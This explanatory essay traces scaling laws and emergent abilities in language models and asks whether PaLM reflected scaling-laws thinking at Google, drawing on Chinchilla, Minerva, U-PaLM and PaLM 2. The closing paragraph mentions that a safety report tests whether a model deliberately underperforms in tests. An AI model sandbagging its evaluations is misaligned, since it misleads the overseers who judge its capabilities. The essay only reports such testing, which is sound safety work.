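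Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the last layers at random and retrained each model 80 times on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. When the questions made up 10 percent of the text, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently. A score near zero on a four-option test means that a model is failing to answer in the required form, so much of this jump came from learning the format and much less from knowledge.

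Google published only one PaLM at each size, so its jumps could also reflect random variation between training runs. A second 62B run might have succeeded on some of the tasks where the first one failed. This is speculation, because the evidence comes from toy networks and partly reset models, and random variation may matter less in a model hundreds of times larger.

Sun and Wang (2025) studied thousands of public models instead of a single family and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against emergence than it seems, because the models differed in data and design and would have crossed any threshold at different sizes. Averaging over them would smooth out individual jumps, just as averaging over tasks does.

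### Forecasting a larger model

Laboratories want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it, especially if the ability could be dangerous. Schaeffer and colleagues note that emergent abilities raise the possibility that larger models will acquire dangerous skills without warning. Schaeffer was more reassuring in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

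Even if that is right, a smooth curve only helps a forecaster who can find it in advance. Wei and colleagues saw LaMDA's loss improving on the six tasks but could not tell from it where the scores would rise sharply. One common approach is to predict the loss from the training compute, and then the task score from the loss. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at about the same loss, which gives some support to the second step. But Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models had the same perplexity and very different abilities, after a change in the kind of text involved.

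Forecasts of task scores seem to work better when less varies between the models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy followed simple power laws in training compute under controlled conditions. It describes predictions of task scores as much noisier than predictions of loss across models built in different ways by different teams.

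*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network, on the grounds that some tasks improve with scale while others level off or get worse. The network is trained on data from public models and predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

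An average error of two points is good enough for many purposes, but it can hide a large error on one task. Forecasting is still hard for a task like Word in Context before PaLM, where every earlier score was at chance and so gave almost no information. A forecast would then have to rely on the token losses, but on LaMDA's classification tasks these fell for right and wrong answers alike until shortly before the score rose.

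## Whether PaLM brought scaling-laws thinking into Google

Rewon Child and David Luan both worked at OpenAI before they co-authored the PaLM paper, and PaLM was about four times the size of LaMDA, until then Google's largest dense language model. These facts don't show that former OpenAI staff brought scaling-laws thinking to Google, that they used it to plan PaLM, or that it changed what the company built next. Each of those claims could be true without the others. New hires can bring an idea that their team doesn't use, and a team can take a formula from a published paper without hiring anyone.

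### Luan's account of Google Brain

Luan was roughly the thirtieth person to join OpenAI and led its engineering for two and a half to three years. He then led Google's work on large language models for about a year, and was one of the leaders of Google Brain, before starting Adept in January 2022. In a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalled that while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, he worried every day that Google would get there first. Google had the chips, and its researcher Noam Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model.

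Luan says Google had no way to give one project enough chips. Google Brain rationed them through an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace, where researchers spent credits on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone planning a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to do without chips. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

This is one participant's recollection, and it reflects well on the strategy of making a few big bets, which Luan says he pushed at OpenAI. He saw the marketplace from the inside only after GPT-3, so his claim that it held Google back before then is partly a guess.

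If the account is right that Shazeer wanted a trillion-parameter model before GPT-3 existed, Google did not need anyone from OpenAI to suggest scale. Luan might instead have brought a habit of concentrating resources. PaLM trained on 6,144 chips for 50 days, which the marketplace would have made very difficult. It is not publicly known who secured the chips or whether Luan had a part in it.

The case that Child brought scaling-laws thinking into Google is even weaker. The 2020 scaling-laws paper credits Child with work on the Transformer code, and Child was probably at Google only briefly. If Child was still at NVIDIA in late 2021, Child joined Google after its researchers had published their own scaling laws.

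### Scaling at Google before PaLM

In June 2021 four researchers at Google Brain in Zürich published a scaling study of image recognition. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. They found that the error rate E depends on training compute C roughly as

$$E = a\,(C+d)^{-b} + c$$

Without c and d this would be an ordinary power law. The constant c is an error rate that no amount of compute can remove, and d accounts for the images that even a trivial model gets right by always guessing the most common label. Zhai and colleagues cite the 2020 OpenAI paper as the template for this kind of work. They also give similar advice, that with enough data it is better to train a larger model for fewer steps.

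Three months later, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, did the same for translation. Their models had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. A law based on the total number of parameters fitted badly, because enlarging the decoder helped more than enlarging the encoder. They gave each part its own exponent:

$$L = L_\infty + K\,N_e^{-p_e}\,N_d^{-p_d}$$

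Here N_e and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, K is a constant that depends on the test set, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. They fitted the formula to models in which only the encoder or only the decoder had been enlarged, then used it to predict the loss of models in which both had. The predictions accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation in loss and remained accurate for models larger than any used in the fit.

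Ghorbani and colleagues also found that on some test sets, the loss kept falling as models grew, but the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, stopped improving. In another Google study from 2021, which Tay and colleagues summarize, a lower loss did not always bring better results after fine-tuning. So before PaLM, some of Google's researchers knew that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict how useful a model is.

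Google was also building very large models. Its GShard and Switch models had 600 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters, though each token used only about 1.5 billion of them. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Every other layer had 64 small networks, called experts, and a gate selected two of them for each token, so each token used about 97 billion parameters. GLaM beat GPT-3's average score on 29 tasks and took about a third as much energy to train.

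Du and colleagues credit the field's move towards scale to two Google papers, from 2017 and 2019, and OpenAI's scaling-laws paper. Two of Du's co-authors, Orhan Firat and Maxim Krikun, had also worked on the translation study. OpenAI clearly influenced this work, but its published papers are enough to explain that influence.

LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, was a more direct test of the effect of size. Google trained versions with 2 to 137 billion parameters, and *LaMDA* (2022) reports that scaling alone improved conversations but did much less for safety or for groundedness, meaning whether outside sources support the model's claims. Large gains in those required fine-tuning. With PaLM, Google therefore made a larger commitment to dense models, having already tried several ways of scaling.

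### The Chinchilla result

The best available test of whether PaLM's designers applied a scaling law is the model's ratio of parameters to training tokens. The standard for judging that ratio comes from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google but ran its own research. In March 2022, shortly before Google announced PaLM, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens to get the lowest loss. Training a model with that division is called compute-optimal training.

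They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the answer in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, with smaller models training on more tokens. For each budget, the final loss fell as model size increased and then rose again, and the best model was the one with the lowest loss.

Another method fitted one formula to all the runs:

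$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too few tokens. Adding parameters doesn't reduce the last term, which stays large if the model is trained on too few tokens.

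All three methods suggested growing parameters and tokens about equally, so ten times the compute would call for about 3.2 times as many of each. Hoffmann and colleagues give the 2020 advice as 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the corrections made during training and normally shrinks as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. The loss measured partway through a long run is worse than the loss at the end of a short run whose learning rate has fully come down, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

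To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0. It also beat MT-NLG, Child's previous large model, on three of the four common-sense tests with scores for both. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Chinchilla used about two thirds of MT-NLG's training compute.

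### PaLM's size by the Chinchilla rule

The same estimate gives PaLM's token count. With training compute of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and 540 billion parameters,

$$D \approx \frac{C}{6N} = \frac{2.5\times10^{24}}{6 \times 5.4\times10^{11}} \approx 7.7\times10^{11}$$

or about 770 billion tokens. Tay and colleagues give the actual figure as 780 billion. That is 1.4 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20.

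| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and the compute is 120N². Solving for N gives

$$N \approx \sqrt{\frac{2.5\times10^{24}}{120}} \approx 1.44\times10^{11}$$

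So PaLM's compute would have suited a model with about 144 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. Interpolating between the optimal sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues list for various compute budgets gives nearly the same result, 141 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. A model of 520 billion parameters would have needed 11 trillion tokens and almost 14 times PaLM's compute.

These figures make the exact optimum look more certain than it is. The formula-fitting method puts the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, and extending it to PaLM's budget gives roughly 80 billion. The range reported for that method's exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, is implausibly narrow, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the reported confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two large models to compare, and every estimate for PaLM extrapolates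 far beyond the 16-billion-parameter models in the fit.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later reported more reassuring results about the ratio in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They noticed that the original parameter counts could be read in ways that differed by up to 15.2 percent, but when they refitted the law under three readings, they got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. When they deliberately distorted the counts, some kinds of error made the best ratio drift as compute grew, but the main results held even with sizable errors. No plausible correction of this sort would bring the best ratio down to PaLM's 1.4.

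PaLM did not follow the 2020 advice either. It used about eight times GPT-3's compute. For that increase, the 2020 exponents would give a model with about 800 billion parameters and 530 billion tokens, while growing parameters and tokens equally would give about 490 billion parameters and 850 billion tokens. PaLM is much closer to the second. By the Chinchilla standard, its main problem is that it started from GPT-3's proportions, which were already short of tokens.

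This may be a coincidence, since the available chips, time and text also limit a model's size. PaLM's team had settled the design before the Chinchilla paper came out, because the 50-day training run had to begin by mid-February 2022 to finish before the announcement. Colleagues at DeepMind could still have shared early results. The team may well have used scaling laws for other purposes, such as predicting the loss, but PaLM's proportions are not good evidence that a published law determined its size.

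The extra parameters also increased the computing needed to run PaLM after training. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so PaLM needed nearly four times as much per token as a 144-billion-parameter model.

### What Google did with PaLM

Google's first major follow-up, in June 2022, was Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained it in all three of PaLM's sizes and tested it on MATH, a set of 12,000 middle-school and high-school problems. In January 2023, Dean reported that Minerva scored 50.3 percent, compared with the previous best published result of 6.9 percent.

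That comparison overstates the advance. The 6.9 percent was GPT-2's score, and OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1 percent when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it. In addition, Minerva reached 50.3 percent by taking a majority vote over 64 solutions to each problem. The scores for all three sizes, in percent, are more informative.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
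|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62B | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540B | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

With one answer per problem, Minerva 8B beat PaLM 540B, a model more than 60 times its size. For this skill, the right training text mattered more than parameters. Each larger version of Minerva still did better, even though the largest was trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new mixture, compared with 164 billion for the smallest. Training on those 26 billion tokens added about 3 percent to PaLM's original compute. A small team could therefore improve PaLM substantially at this skill without another run on the same scale.

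In October 2022, within seven months of PaLM's announcement, Tay and colleagues at Google published a similar conclusion, that the model's training had ended too early. They took a PaLM 540B snapshot that had used well under half of the full compute and gave it the extra training that produced U-PaLM. It then matched the finished PaLM 540B's average on 26 language tasks. They wrote that PaLM's ratio of tokens to parameters was relatively low and that the 540B model still had "significant headroom".

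In the January 2023 review, Dean called PaLM's results "additional evidence" for scale. "Additional" is accurate, because Google already held that view. Dean also praised a smaller model, with 500 million parameters, that suggested code to 10,000 Google developers and supplied 2.6 percent of all their new code.

Google continued to scale up models in other fields too. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained an image model more than five times as large as any earlier dense one and wrote of the potential for "LLM-like" scaling in vision. Success with language models was plainly part of the motivation. But the team included all four researchers who wrote the 2021 vision study, so the project also continued work begun before PaLM.

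### PaLM 2 and the turn to smaller models

The clearest sign of scaling laws in Google's plans is PaLM 2, which the company announced in May 2023. Google's product page *PaLM 2* gives three reasons for the model's improvement. The first is compute-optimal scaling, which means increasing the model's size and its training data in proportion to each other. This made PaLM 2 smaller, faster and cheaper to run than PaLM. The other two reasons are a more varied and multilingual mixture of text, and changes to the architecture and training objective. Because Google made all three changes together, we can't tell from the page how much of the improvement came from compute-optimal scaling.

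Google did not publish PaLM 2's size. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* relays a CNBC report that it had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. If that is right, PaLM 2 had 10.6 tokens per parameter, over seven times PaLM's ratio but still only about half of Chinchilla's. Its training compute would have been about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly three times PaLM's, with the increase going into data.

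The PaLM 2 announcement emphasized size less than PaLM's had. Ghahramani (2023), in *Introducing PaLM 2*, wrote that Google's research had shown it was "not as simple as 'bigger is better'", and told reporters much the same, according to TechCrunch. By then Google was merging Brain with DeepMind, where the Chinchilla rule came from. PaLM may have strengthened the case for the rule, as an expensive example of a model trained on too few tokens. However, the Chinchilla paper had already used Gopher and GPT-3 as examples of this, and the announcement does not credit PaLM with the change in emphasis.

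Practice has since changed again. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may train a small model on far more tokens, using more compute in training so that each later answer takes less. Google's range of PaLM 2 sizes, the smallest of which could run on a phone, suited this approach.

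Google is still building new generations of models, but it is hard to tell from outside how it now divides their compute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is organized around what the model can do, with sections on misuse for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, testing by outside experts, and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. Scaling laws can help Google plan a training run, but it still has to test the finished model to find out whether it is dangerous.
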